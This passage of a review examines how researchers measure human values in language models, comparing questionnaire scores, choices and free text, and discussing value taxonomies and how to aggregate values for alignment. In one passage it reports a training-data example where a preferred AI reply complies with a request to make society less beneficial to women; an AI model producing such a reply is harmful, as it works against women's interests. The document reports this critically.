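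Much of the wide spread follows from the design, because Greco and colleagues assigned characteristics such as happiness, trust and national pride and then asked about them. A model told that its character is very happy is following instructions when it reports being very happy. The spread shows that gpt-oss-20B can keep to a description, but not that it can predict how people who fit that description would answer other questions.

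### Societies that change

Even an accurate position on the map can go out of date. Daryani and colleagues compared answers from four models with survey results collected between about 1999 and 2023, using three or four waves for each of 40 countries. Only Russia, Colombia, the Philippines and Cyprus had changed little over the period.

The researchers first gave each model a country but no year, then found the survey wave closest to its answer. For Gemini, this wave was on average 4.5 years older than the latest one. The gap was 4.7 years for Qwen, 6.0 for GPT-5.5 and 7.0 for Claude. The researchers conclude that the models' pictures of countries are several years out of date. But a model can't match a wave later than the latest one, so random errors in its answers also make it look out of date. A model that matched waves at random would be about 1.2 waves behind on average, and Claude,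 which had the largest lag, was 0.97 waves behind. The lag may therefore reflect imprecise answers as much as old information.

The evidence on change itself is stronger. When Daryani and colleagues named both the country and the year, the models usually moved countries in roughly the right direction. Getting the direction right was easy, since most of the countries moved towards secular-rational and self-expression values. For the ten countries that had moved in a clear direction, the models typically covered too little of the distance: 45% for Claude, 56% for Gemini, 58% for GPT-5.5 and 68% for Qwen. For the four countries that had hardly changed, all the models showed more movement than the surveys did.

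Daryani and colleagues also tested whether the models' answers reflected when a country had changed. They compared each model's movement between two survey waves with the country's real movement in the same period, then repeated the comparison with the periods shuffled. Shuffling makes no difference if a model's answers reflect only the general trend. Gemini matched the real periods better than the shuffled ones in every version of the test, Claude and GPT-5.5 did so in some versions, and Qwen never did. Naming the year of the latest survey didn't bring the answers any closer to that survey than naming the country alone.

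Reversals are a harder test, because a model can't get them right by following the general trend. Six countries had clearly reversed course: India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe. Daryani and colleagues tested four models on each country and counted a success if the model turned sharply at the right wave and covered at least half the real distance around the turn. The models succeeded in 4 of 24 cases: Claude and GPT-5.5 on Japan, GPT-5.5 on Indonesia, and Gemini on Jordan. Claude also reversed direction at the right time for Zimbabwe, but covered only 19% of the distance.

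## Whether questionnaire scores match what models choose and write

Researchers who give a language model a values questionnaire usually hope to learn how it will behave with its users. They assume that ratings, choices and free text reveal the same value profile. If so, a model that rates a description of someone who values security as very much like itself should also tend to choose the more cautious of two plans and mention safety when it writes advice. Some studies average results from several formats into one profile, which makes sense only if the formats give similar results.

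A model's questionnaire scores could disagree with what it chooses and writes simply because the model can't tell which value a situation involves, and so can't apply its priorities there.

### Recognising the value in a text

*Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models recognize values in 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten values. The models had to rank the three values that each text expressed most clearly. For a remark that people should study and gain knowledge independently, for example, the correct answer was self-direction. Across 20 models, the first answer was correct for 68.3% of the texts, and the correct value was among the three answers for 89.2%. The best model, Gemma 4 26B, gave the correct value as its first answer for 85.9% of the texts.

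About half of the wrong first answers (51%) were neighbours of the correct value on the circle, compared with 24% if the models had distributed the same wrong labels at random. Some of the errors were mostly in one direction. The models labelled 29.5% of the universalism texts as benevolence, but only 2.9% of the benevolence texts as universalism, so they can mistake a demand for equal rights for kindness to people nearby. Qwen2.5-Coder 14B made this mistake with 80% of the universalism texts.

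People find the task hard too. Two annotators labelled each text and chose the same value for only 62.4% of them. A single annotator agreed with the reference label 78.1% of the time, less often than Gemma did. However, the reference labels came from two other models, GPT-4.1 mini and ValueLlama, a model trained to detect values in text. The researchers kept only the texts on which these two agreed, about a third of those both had labelled, and this probably made the test easier for models. But the models were also at a disadvantage, because the annotators had a guide to Schwartz's definitions while the models saw only the names of the values, such as "universalism", which are not always self-explanatory. On the 611 texts where both annotators confirmed the reference label, the models were still right only 70.6% of the time. They can usually find the right part of the circle but often confuse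 neighbouring values.

### Ten models and 47 people

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared questionnaire answers with choices in everyday situations. Its dataset, VALACT-15K, starts from 3,000 posts in which Reddit users describe problems with work, money, education, relationships or ethics. For each post, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 each wrote ten possible actions, one for each Schwartz value, and the researchers divided the 20 actions into five four-option questions. On a sample of 50 questions, two experts identified the action that matched a given value with 91.3% accuracy.

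Ten models from American and Chinese developers, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, answered these questions and the 40-item PVQ. Fifty-five people in the United States also answered the PVQ and about 107 of the 15,000 questions each. Huang and colleagues kept the 47 who passed at least three of five attention checks. They compared how highly each group rated the ten values with how often it chose the corresponding actions.

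| Profiles compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Models' PVQ scores and models' choices | .32 |
| People's PVQ scores and people's choices | .41 |
| Models' PVQ scores and people's PVQ scores | .91 |
| Models' choices and people's choices | .99 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that models and people share a "knowledge-action gap". The difference between .32 and .41 is too small to matter. These appear to be correlations between average profiles, so each is calculated from only ten pairs of numbers, and the 95% confidence interval for .41 runs from about −.3 to .8.

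The choices of any two models correlated at .99 or above, while correlations between individual people ranged from −.79 to .98. Huang and colleagues infer that training has given all the models the same narrow set of values. But part of the difference arises because most of the models answered all 15,000 questions and each person answered far fewer, which makes the random error in one person's profile about 12 times as large as in a model's. People also changed their answer about 31% of the time when a question was repeated with its options in a different order. The average profile of 47 Americans also correlated with the models' shared profile at .99, which is hard to explain if that profile is a product of training.

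### What a weak correlation can mean

The correlations of .32 and .41 could mean that the PVQ and the scenario questions measure different things, or that models and people do not act on the values they profess. The rest of the table favours the first explanation. The models' PVQ profile is much closer to people's PVQ profile than to the models' own choices, so the question format affects the profile more than whether a person or a model answers.

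One of the scenario questions shows how this can happen. A mother writes that her son's father wants to take the three-year-old to his new partner's house, where there will be a bouncy castle, although the parents had agreed to discuss such introductions first. She can insist on being consulted in future, propose a meeting to clarify the agreement, focus on the fun the boy will have, or remind her ex-partner of the family traditions they agreed to uphold. Most people would probably propose the meeting, whatever their values. Bringing up family traditions would be strange in the circumstances, and even someone who cares deeply about tradition might avoid it.

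Suppose Ana puts security first on the PVQ and Ben puts it last. In a set of questions where the average option is chosen 25% of the time, the security options are mostly dull precautions, so Ana chooses them 20% of the time and Ben 10%. Security ranks near the bottom of Ana's choices, which doesn't match her questionnaire profile. But she still chooses it twice as often as Ben, so the difference between their questionnaire answers also appears in their choices. If Ana had chosen security less often than Ben, that would be real evidence of inconsistency.

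To tell these cases apart, researchers have to compare respondents with one another on each value, as psychologists do when they relate people's values to their behaviour. Average profiles don't allow that comparison, and it would be difficult for the ten models anyway because their choices hardly differ. Didenko and colleagues cite two other studies, one using a donation task, that found correlations of about .3 or less between models' values and their actions.

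Huang and colleagues also told four models to favour a particular value. When asked for the option that best expressed the value, the models chose correctly 88.7% of the time. This is higher than in the Russian study, partly because there were four options instead of ten. When the models were asked to answer as a person who strongly holds the value, accuracy fell slightly, with the largest drop, 3.9 percentage points, for Gemini. Huang and colleagues call this "role-play resistance" and describe the models as "not willing" to act on what they know. A simpler explanation is that people who strongly value achievement don't always pick the most ambitious option, so a model that plays such a person well should sometimes pick another.

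### Ratings, choices and free text about the same situations

The scenario questions in VALACT-15K have no items in common with the PVQ. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *STONIC*, designed a closer comparison by using the same 5,144 situations in three formats:

- Rating: the model sees one ready-made response to the situation and rates how similar it is to its own thoughts, using the PVQ's six answers.
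- Choice: the model sees two ready-made responses and picks one. It gets each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time.
- Free text: the model sees only the situation and writes what should be done and why.

Each model then chose between its own free answer and the ready-made responses. The models also filled in the 40-item PVQ, which the researchers analysed separately because none of its items correspond to the situations.

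The situations come from four existing collections. Three of them provide two responses to each situation: AIRiskDilemmas (3,000 conflicts about the use of AI), DailyDilemmas (1,360 everyday problems) and MoralChoice (680 short moral choices). The fourth, *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025), supplies 104 situations with five responses each. It was designed to improve on questionnaires and is described below. Each collection counts equally in the results.

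Chetvergov and colleagues tested 35 configurations, each an open model with fixed settings. Twenty used models trained to follow instructions, and 15 used base models, which only continue a text. They counted a result as supported only if at least 80% of the situations in every collection had usable data. The result also had to remain significant after correction for the number of tests, point the same way in at least three collections, and not reverse when they left out any one collection.

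| Relation | Configurations with a result | Configurations that met every criterion | Median size |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chooses the response it rated higher | 17 | 10 | 23 percentage points above chance |
| The model prefers its own free answer | 24 | 17 | .79 on a scale from −1 to 1 |
| The order of the options changes the choice | 23 | 18 | Up to 16 points in either direction |
| Ratings and choices show the same value profile | 17 | 0 | Rank correlation .73 |
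| Ratings and free text show the same value profile | 18 | 0 | Rank correlation .44 |
| Choices and free text show the same value profile | 23 | 0 | Rank correlation .50 |

Ratings predict choices. The effect was positive for all 17 configurations in all four collections, and the seven that did not qualify seem to have failed only because they gave too few usable answers. The 23-point figure is probably an underestimate, because Chetvergov and colleagues counted a pair with equal ratings as half a success. For example, if 30% of the pairs were tied and the model chose the higher-rated response in 83% of the rest, the result would still be 23 points.

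The preference for the model's own answer is very strong, but it may have little to do with values. The free-text prompt includes a request for reasons, while many of the ready-made responses are actions without reasons, so the model's own answer has the advantage of an explanation. It is also in the model's own style. A fairer test would compare it with an answer of similar length that another model wrote for the same prompt.

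The effect of option order was significant in all 18 configurations with enough data. One configuration chose the first option 66% of the time and another 39%, although each option came first equally often. Effects this large make the fixed order of options in Didenko and colleagues' test a more serious problem.

None of the comparisons of value profiles met the criteria, but this does not show that the profiles differ. To convert responses into values, Chetvergov and colleagues relied mainly on ValueLlama, which found no value in 47% of the free answers. No configuration had values for more than 78% of its answers on average, so none could have reached 80% in every collection. The use of the same ready-made responses and value labels for both profiles can explain the high correlation between ratings and choices. If a model chooses what it rated highly, the two profiles will be similar even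 if every label is wrong.

A comparison within each situation is more demanding. The researchers measured how much closer the values in a model's free answer were to its ratings for the same situation than to its ratings for a random one. On a scale where 1 means identical proportions, the median gain was only .07, compared with about .67 for ratings and choices. A model's free answer may well raise something that none of the ready-made responses mention. Asked about a divorce, GLM-4.7 Flash favored three different answers, all of which a sensible person might recommend. It gave its highest rating to a response about personal growth and a support network, consistently chose a different response in the pairs, and wrote in its free answer about finding a lawyer and making a plan.

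### The questionnaire and the free text

Didenko and colleagues cite a much lower figure from STONIC, a median correlation of .0367 between a model's PVQ profile and its free text, which the paper's appendix confirms. The median is across 14 configurations, with correlations ranging from −.18 to .46, eight of them positive. This differs from the .44 in the table above, which compares free text with ratings of responses to the same situations and does not involve the PVQ.

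A correlation close to zero looks like strong evidence against questionnaires. But each of the 14 correlations compares two rankings of only ten values, and random rankings of that length would produce correlations with a standard deviation of .33. The average rankings show where the formats disagree:

| Value | PVQ | Ratings | Choices | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
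| Universalism | 2 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Benevolence | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Hedonism | 4 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Security | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Stimulation | 6 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Achievement | 7 | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Tradition | 8 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Conformity | 9 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Power | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 |

The PVQ and free text disagree most about universalism, but its ninth place in free text depends on which program scored the answers. ValueLlama detected universalism in only 4.5% of the answers. When Chetvergov and colleagues gave the same extracted statements to another program, DeBERTa, universalism came first. The programs measure slightly different things, since DeBERTa checks whether a value is present and ValueLlama checks whether the text supports it. The average rankings for the PVQ and free text correlate at .15, but moving universalism alone from ninth to first would raise the correlation to .48.

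The situations also affect which values appear in the free answers. Security was the leading value in AIRiskDilemmas and MoralChoice, conformity in DailyDilemmas, and benevolence in the Value Portrait situations. People who write about a burglary will mention security more often than people who write about a birthday, whatever their priorities. So the figure of .04 shows that researchers can't use a PVQ profile to predict which values ValueLlama will find in these answers, but it is much weaker evidence that the models lack stable priorities.

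Chetvergov and colleagues also trained simple predictors on the models' internal activations to look for a common basis. Predictors of ratings still worked on a different collection of situations, but predictors of choices did worse there than a baseline with shuffled answers. The researchers found no evidence of a single internal signal behind all the choices.

### Items checked against human answers

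Han and colleagues wanted realistic test items with better value labels. They took 104 real questions from chatbot users, Reddit and the advice column Dear Abby, and had GPT-4o write five different responses to each. They recruited 681 people online, who rated how similar the responses were to their own thoughts and filled in the 21-item PVQ. On average, 46 people rated each response. If people with high security scores rated a response closer to their own thoughts than others did, for example, it became a security item. Models rate the same responses on the same scale.

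Han and colleagues' method labels a text by the values of the people who agree with it, which can differ greatly from the values the text is judged to express. When they tried the method on samples from two older datasets, it confirmed only 5% of the value labels in one and 10% in the other. They also asked GPT-4o to write responses that expressed a specified value, and only 11.25% appealed to people who held that value. The options in VALACT-15K were produced in a similar way, which is another reason to doubt that choosing them reflects a person's PVQ priorities.

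Han and colleagues attribute the mismatches to annotators' biases and stereotypes. That may be unfair to the annotators, because a text can clearly express security and still give advice that people who value security dislike.

The statistical threshold for the new items is also rather low. A response had to correlate with a value at more than .3 in either direction and be significant at the 5% level. With 46 respondents, a correlation of this size occurs by chance about 4% of the time. Han and colleagues tested 520 responses against ten values, so they could expect about 220 such correlations even if none of the responses were related to values, and they found 549. Many of the items must be real, but up to 40% could be due to chance. Testing the items again with new respondents would remove most of these.

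In tests of 44 models, benevolence, security and self-direction scored highest, and tradition, power and achievement scored lowest. The last three also scored low when models answered the PVQ in Huang and colleagues' study, but in that study universalism scored near the top and security did not.

Human validation also doesn't automatically carry over to models. If people who care about benevolence tend to agree with a response, agreement is evidence of benevolence in a person, but a model might agree because the response is polite and well organised. The models also only rate responses, so the method doesn't test whether they would choose or write similar ones. When Chetvergov and colleagues compared the human correlations with the values that five scoring methods found in the same responses, the typical correlation was close to zero for every method.

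### Scoring what models write

Researchers can also do without ratings and analyse ordinary text. In Generative Psychometrics for Values, which Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, a language model first breaks the text into short statements that reveal a value, such as "desire to perform well on the next exam". ValueLlama, which the team trained for this purpose, then judges whether each statement is relevant to a given value. If it is, and the statement supports or opposes the value, the score is

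score = probability of support − probability of opposition

A statement with a .85 probability of supporting achievement and a .05 probability of opposing it scores .80. The average over all relevant statements is the writer's score for achievement. The method works with any list of values and any text, so researchers can measure a model in the setting where they plan to use it.

The team first tested the method on 791 blogs, comparing it with an established tool that counts value-related words. For the four higher-order values, the two tools' scores for the same value correlated at only .04 to .09. Ye and colleagues describe these correlations as "not strong" but in the expected direction. The tools share less than 1% of their variance, so at least one must be a poor measure of the bloggers' values. Ye and colleagues blame word counting and give a good example, in which the word "money"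 counts towards power even though the text is about finding money and handing it to the police. Comparing both tools with the bloggers' own PVQ answers would have been a better test.

Ye and colleagues then used ValueLlama to score 17 language models. Adjacent values on Schwartz's circle tended to correlate positively across the models and distant ones negatively, whereas nearly all the questionnaire correlations were positive. Ye and colleagues take the match with Schwartz's circle as evidence of validity, but they also suggest that ValueLlama has learned how values relate and uses this knowledge in its scoring. If so, the pattern may come from ValueLlama rather than the models it scores.

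Scores from text were also better than questionnaire scores at predicting which of two models is safer. A classifier was right 85.6% of the time with scores from text and 56.7% of the time with questionnaire scores, compared with 50% by chance. The comparison favours text because the safety ratings and the prompts for the text came from the same benchmark, as in the psycho-lexical study, while the questionnaires contained no prompts from it.

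Ye and colleagues compared several value systems in the same test and found that the dimensions the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede developed to compare national cultures predicted safety better than Schwartz's values. Models that scored higher on long-term orientation, which emphasises future rewards, tended to be safer, and models that scored higher on masculinity, which puts competition and success ahead of care, tended to be less safe. This is a reason not to treat Schwartz's list as the obvious choice for every purpose, but it doesn't show that Hofstede's dimensions describe models better. Seventeen models is a small sample for choosing between value systems, and dimensions that distinguish the averages of countries may not describe individual people, let alone chatbots.

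Chetvergov and colleagues' results raise further doubts about ValueLlama's scoring. Three annotators marked which values were present in 200 free answers, and ValueLlama matched their labels least well of the three scoring methods tested. On a measure where .5 is chance and 1 is perfect, ValueLlama scored .59, DeBERTa .78, and FULCRA .89, though FULCRA had scores for only 91 of the answers. The test doesn't quite suit ValueLlama, which was trained to detect support for and opposition to values. But the researchers also examined eight answers in which ValueLlama had detected nothing and DeBERTa had detected a strong value, and all eight contained an explicit statement about a value.

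### Sorting tasks

A model that rates statements can give the top score to everything that sounds good. Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, prevent this with a Q-sort, a task in which respondents arrange statements in columns of fixed size. They wrote 140 moral statements to cover Schwartz's 19 values and used nine columns, with eight statements each in the top and bottom columns and 28 in the middle one. Thirty-five people living in 22 countries sorted the statements by hand. Twelve models ranked all 140 from highest to lowest priority, and a program divided each ranking into the same columns. Each model produced ten rankings at each of two temperatures.

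Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B ranked the 140 statements identically every time, even at a temperature of 0.7. This consistency is suspicious, since a model could achieve it by copying the order in which it received the statements. By contrast, two runs of GPT-5.1 correlated at only .47 on average.

For GPT-5.1, the wording of the prompt mattered more than this random variation. By the formula for alpha, the averages of two sets of three runs should correlate at about .73 if the wording makes no difference. When Zheng and colleagues paraphrased the prompt, the averages correlated at .10 at a temperature of 0 and at .30 at a temperature of 0.7. Forcing a model to set priorities doesn't guarantee that it will keep them when someone rewords the prompt.

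Zheng and colleagues mainly wanted to compare how people and models organise values. They found three typical viewpoints among the 35 people, which they call empathic protection, civic decency, and liberty and accountability, and used them to place the 140 statements on a map. They made a similar map for each model and measured how well it matched the human one. The best matches were modest, at .37 on one measure and .18 on another.

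These figures are hard to interpret because the human map is based on differences between people, while each model's map is based on differences between repeated runs of that model. The variation between runs may be little more than noise. The method can't produce a map for a model that answers identically in every run, which is why five of the 24 combinations of model and temperature had no score.

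Comparing priorities directly avoids the problem. Zheng and colleagues correlated each model's average ranking with whichever of the three human viewpoints it matched best. The median correlation was .14 and the highest was .33, far below the .91 between models and people on the PVQ. Averaging 40 PVQ items into ten values hides many disagreements about individual statements that a ranking of 140 statements shows. But because models are so sensitive to wording, some of the disagreement could come from the prompt. The researchers have not yet tested whether a model's ranking predicts what it does in a concrete situation.

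## What a taxonomy can and cannot do in place of a definition

A taxonomy can let researchers compare findings about values before they agree on what a value is, much as a common temperature scale let people compare thermometer readings long before physicists agreed on what heat was. Two researchers may disagree about whether a value is a goal, a belief or a standard of conduct and still agree that supporters of Israeli nationalist parties scored higher on security than liberals did. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem et al., 2024) reviewed 411 papers on alignment from several fields. The papers often used different names for the same value, such as "capability" and "competence", or studied its opposite, such as bias instead of fairness. Sorting them onto an extended version of Schwartz's list made it possible to see which values the field had studied without first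 settling what a value is.

A map of values also shows which ones tend to conflict, which a plain list of principles does not. This is partly why *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) recommends Schwartz's theory as a starting point for AI. With such a map, a developer who makes a model more cautious knows to check whether it has also become less supportive of unconventional choices.

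Vague boundaries between values also do little harm in a taxonomy. When Schwartz and his colleagues separated humility from tradition in 2012, they moved a boundary without changing the order of values around the circle. To define tradition strictly, they would have had to decide whether it includes modesty.

People came to trust thermometers because different ones gave similar readings. Schwartz's questionnaires pass a similar test fairly well when people take them. Researchers have not yet shown the same for language models, whose questionnaire scores barely match the values that scoring programs find in their free text. The case for using a taxonomy without a definition is therefore stronger for people than for models.

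### Choosing items takes a working definition

Deciding what to ask in a values questionnaire requires some idea of what counts as a value, and so does looking for values in text.

In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) looked for human values in datasets for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which developers train a model towards the answers raters prefer. Five annotators gave each of 6,501 examples from a dataset by the AI company Anthropic one of seven value labels. The largest category, with 37% of the examples, was "information seeking", which included a user asking where to get a flu vaccination. Information seeking is hardly a value on Schwartz's definition, since people look up a clinic to stay healthy, not because looking things up is a guiding principle in their lives.

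*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), a study of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, uses "value" even more broadly, to mean any normative consideration that appears to influence a reply to a subjective question. Clarity and thoroughness therefore count as values. Rokeach might have accepted them as ways of behaving, but they have no obvious place among Schwartz's ten values.

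So a taxonomy does need some definition, but it can be much looser than the one philosophers look for, because other researchers can check how much the results depend on it. Someone who rejects information seeking as a value can remove it from Obi and colleagues' results. Knowledge then accounts for 49% of the remaining examples, duty for 15%, and justice and rights for 5%, and the order of the six categories stays the same. Schwartz's team did the opposite check by testing additions to his list. Such checks can't reveal a value that nobody thought of, though a definition tested only on familiar examples has the same limitation.

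### Lists for different purposes

Even with a good working definition, what belongs on the list depends on what the list is for.

| Taxonomy | Purpose | Main source | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz | Comparing people's priorities | Requirements of human life, earlier theories and surveys | 10 or 19 values |
| Obi and colleagues | Auditing training data | Philosophy and related journals | 7 categories |
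| Shen and colleagues | Organising alignment research | Schwartz's list and 411 papers | 69 values in 12 types |
| Huang and colleagues | Describing Claude's replies | 308,210 conversations | 3,307 values in 5 groups |

Obi and colleagues searched nine journal databases for the phrase "human value", assigned each selected article a value based on its theme, and grouped the results. Their list therefore reflects what academics write about. Duty and justice have their own categories, but excitement, power and tradition do not. Wealth and sustainability both come under "well-being and peace", although Schwartz puts wealth under power and sustainability under universalism, on opposite sides of his circle of values. An audit using Obi and colleagues' categories could not show whether a dataset favours wealth over sustainability or the reverse.

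They labelled the examples by hand, trained a classifier on the labels, and ran it on three whole datasets. People checked 500 of its results and agreed with 84%. Raters had compared pairs of answers in Anthropic's dataset, so the preferred and rejected answers have separate rows in the table.

| Dataset | Knowledge | Information seeking | Justice and rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, preferred answers | 33.84% | 31.71% | 1.76% |
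| Anthropic, rejected answers | 33.71% | 31.82% | 1.76% |
| OpenAI WebGPT | 78.17% | 5.67% | 0.04% |
| Alpaca GPT-4 | 66.56% | 26.45% | 0.17% |

The authors conclude that the datasets underrepresent justice and other prosocial values. But the preferred and rejected answers contain almost the same mix of values, so the percentages reflect what users ask about, not which values the raters favoured. The classifier could hardly have found a difference, because it read at most 128 tokens (about 100 words) and the two conversations in a pair normally differ only in the last reply. In longer conversations, it probably read the same text twice. For the other two datasets, it read only one answer to each question.

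The labels also identify the value at stake without showing whether the answer serves it. In one example labelled "civility and tolerance", the user asks for ways to make society less beneficial to women, and the preferred reply complies. Label counts also don't show how a model will behave, since a dataset might contain very few conversations about slavery and still teach a model to condemn it every time.

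Shen and colleagues started from Schwartz's list and added values they found in the literature. They placed most additions under one of his ten values, such as privacy under self-direction. For the rest they created a new group, "desired values for AI tools", with usability (such as accessibility and adaptability) and human-likeness (such as transparency and autonomy). These are mostly qualities that people want in a product, so they are closer to what Steinert calls "value" than to the "values" that guide a person's life. Nobody has collected survey answers to show where usability belongs on Schwartz's circle, or whether people who care about it care less about something else.

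The list is still useful for finding gaps. The reviewers marked 26 of the 69 values as unexamined by any paper in their collection, including loyalty, family security and protecting the environment. The 26 include six of the seven security values, yet the reviewers also give safety as an example of research on conservation values. Either the gap is smaller than it looks, or AI researchers mean something different by "safety" than Schwartz means by "security".

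Huang and colleagues derived their list of values from conversations. They started with 700,000 of them, all from one week in February 2025, and kept the 44% that called for interpretation more than facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then named the values in each conversation. A clustering program grouped the 3,307 names by similarity of meaning, and the researchers edited the results. The five largest groups are practical, epistemic, social, protective and personal values. Practical and epistemic values make up more than half of the values found. The five most common individual values are helpfulness (in 23.4% of conversations), professionalism, transparency, clarity and thoroughness.

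Human reviewers judged that the extracted values accurately represented the conversations 98.8% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because accepting a plausible label is easier than choosing the same label independently. The researchers also acknowledge that Claude may tend to find helpfulness when it judges its own conversations. Their comparison of Claude with users is uneven, since they counted values that Claude implied but only counted users' values when users stated them explicitly.

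They report that every value on Schwartz's and Rokeach's lists seems to have an equivalent among Claude's, but matches are easy to find among 3,307 names. Looking for Claude's values on the human lists is more informative. Schwartz's list has no value for logical coherence or analytical rigour. Ye and colleagues derived a rationality factor from model text, which suggests the same gap, though it may only be a gap when the list is used to describe assistants.

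Anthropic's longer list groups value names by meaning into a tree, which can show that "patient autonomy" and "team autonomy" are related but not which values compete. For an assistant's ordinary work, the list covers more than Schwartz's, but Schwartz's circle is more useful for learning what a person is likely to give up for security.

### Can a value word judge an action?

Suppose a factory pollutes a region but also brings jobs. Tzeng and Dignum point out that one person can defend it as good for the community while another opposes it as harmful, both appealing to self-transcendence. They conclude that Schwartz's values are usually too abstract to link directly to behaviour.

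Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, make the same complaint about most accounts of values. If developers are to train a model on values, they argue, the values must meet three requirements:

1. People can understand them.
2. They are clear enough to judge a language model's behaviour by.
3. There is some way to aggregate or reconcile the values of different people.

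Schwartz's values meet the first requirement well, since even 11-year-olds understood the portraits in his questionnaire, but they do much worse on the second. Klingefjord and colleagues therefore draw on the philosopher Charles Taylor and define values as criteria that people use in making choices and that are not merely instrumental. When someone picks a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend, "Is it open?" is merely instrumental, but "Is it quiet enough for us to really talk?" counts as a value because it expresses something the person cares about for its own sake.

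They test the idea on a message from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion and asks what she should do. The table gives some of the value words that might guide a reply, and slightly reworded criteria from people in their study.

| Value words | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Freedom, agency | Does the reply encourage her to make her own choice, without any other agenda? |
| Authority, tradition | Does the reply help her find people with more wisdom and life experience who can give her perspective? |

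A rater might compare three replies: a question about what matters most to her as she decides, a question about whether she trusts an older relative or someone at her church enough to talk to them, and a statement that her church forbids abortion and she must obey. A rater given only the word "tradition" could approve of both the second and third replies. The criterion about wise people distinguishes them, because the third reply doesn't suggest anyone she could talk to.

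The criteria also show that one reply can serve values that sit opposite each other on the circle. Freedom belongs to self-direction, which is opposite tradition, but a reply could meet both criteria by asking the girl what matters to her and suggesting an older person to talk to.

A drawback of this precision is that someone who believes abortion is wrong may feel that a criterion about finding wise people leaves out what he cares about. Klingefjord and colleagues reply that slogans such as "abortion is murder" are not values in their sense, and that they use interviews to get from the slogan to what a person pays attention to when choosing. In their study, people whose first answers sounded ideological were no less likely than other participants to say that the resulting values expressed what they cared about. This is evidence against the worry, but it shows that people accepted the criteria,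 not that the criteria replaced their original convictions.

The criteria may also be less specific to a situation than they seem. Participants saw criteria that other people had written for the same request and for two unrelated requests, one about a boy who refuses to do his homework and one about the weapons used in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. They picked criteria written for the same request as wise 38.2% of the time, and criteria written for the other requests 38.3% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the criteria generalise. It could equally mean that much of their content is general good advice. However, a program had selected the criteria for similarity to each participant's own values, which would reduce any difference between the two rates.

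A defender of the map can answer that it was never meant to judge single replies, and that it can still help people write the criteria. For example, someone who goes round the circle with the girl's message in mind will come to security and ask whether she is safe at home and has access to a doctor, which neither criterion in the table covers. Used this way, the map is a checklist, and someone still has to turn each word on it into a question about the case.

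### From what people value to what an AI should serve

A hundred people live beside the invented Lake Orrin, and an AI system has to propose rules for swimming there. Their positions run from −1 (let everyone decide for themselves) to +1 (protect everyone strictly). Sixty villagers are at +1 and forty are at −1. The average is

(60 × 1 + 40 × (−1)) / 100 = 0.2

which describes a mild preference for protection that nobody in the village has. A village where all one hundred people are at 0.2 would have the same average, but there a mild rule would suit everyone.

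Reporting the whole distribution instead of the average corrects the description, but the system still has to choose a rule. It could try to keep the rule close to people's positions in several ways:

| What the system minimises | Resulting rule |
|---|---|
| The sum of everyone's distances from the rule | +1 |
| The sum of the squared distances | +0.2 |
| The distance of the person furthest from the rule | 0 |

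The villagers' answers are the same in every row. In the first, the majority gets exactly what it wants and the minority gets nothing. We cannot tell from the answers whether that is fair. Asking the villagers which method they prefer does not solve this, because someone has to decide how to count those answers too. Tzeng and Dignum describe combining people's values as a normative problem and a problem of social choice, not merely one of optimisation.

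A description of values is easily mistaken for a recommendation. Shen and colleagues take the goal of alignment to be that AI systems do what people morally ought to do, as individuals or society define it. They then call loyalty and environmental protection important for alignment but overlooked. Their review shows that these values are on the list and that no paper in the collection studied them. The same is true of social power, but few people would conclude that AI systems ought to pursue more of it, so the case for protecting the environment has to rest on something other than the list.

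An ordinary definition would not help here, because the villagers could agree on what "security" means and still disagree about the lake. Only a definition with moral content could settle the matter. The philosopher Iason Gabriel offers one, describing values as facts about what is good or bad and what ought to be promoted, but Klingefjord and colleagues object that it is too vague to use. So the gap between what people value and what an AI should do is a weakness of value maps, but not a reason to prefer the available definitions.

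Klingefjord and colleagues try to bridge the gap without averaging. They argue that averaging loses the knowledge of which value suits which situation and doesn't account for how people's values improve as they learn. GPT-4 interviewed 500 people, representative of the US population in age, sex and political affiliation, and wrote each person's criteria on a "values card". It then wrote short stories in which someone moves from one card to another, and participants said whether that person had become wiser. If most agreed, the researchers drew an arrow between the cards. The resulting "moral graph" has 85 cards and 100 arrows.

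To find the wisest cards, the researchers used PageRank, an algorithm designed to rank web pages. It passes support along the arrows, so if people judge card B wiser than card A, and card C wiser than card B, then C also gains from the first judgement. In the abortion case, a card called "Informed Autonomy", from a woman who had considered having an abortion, rose to the top under PageRank as more people took part, but slipped slightly when the researchers counted only direct votes.

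Participants liked the process, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value had not come out as the wisest. However, GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and the researchers acknowledge that their method is vulnerable to bias from the model. One card's success is also weak evidence that the method finds expertise. More importantly, majority agreement and PageRank are ways of counting people's judgements, like the methods for Lake Orrin. The moral graph may well be a better choice than an average, but it needs the same kind of moral defence.

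### Schwartz's values as steering targets

Some researchers set aside the question of which values an AI should serve and ask whether they can move a model to any chosen position on a map of values. Schwartz's theory predicts that strengthening one value will also strengthen its neighbours on the map and weaken its opposites.

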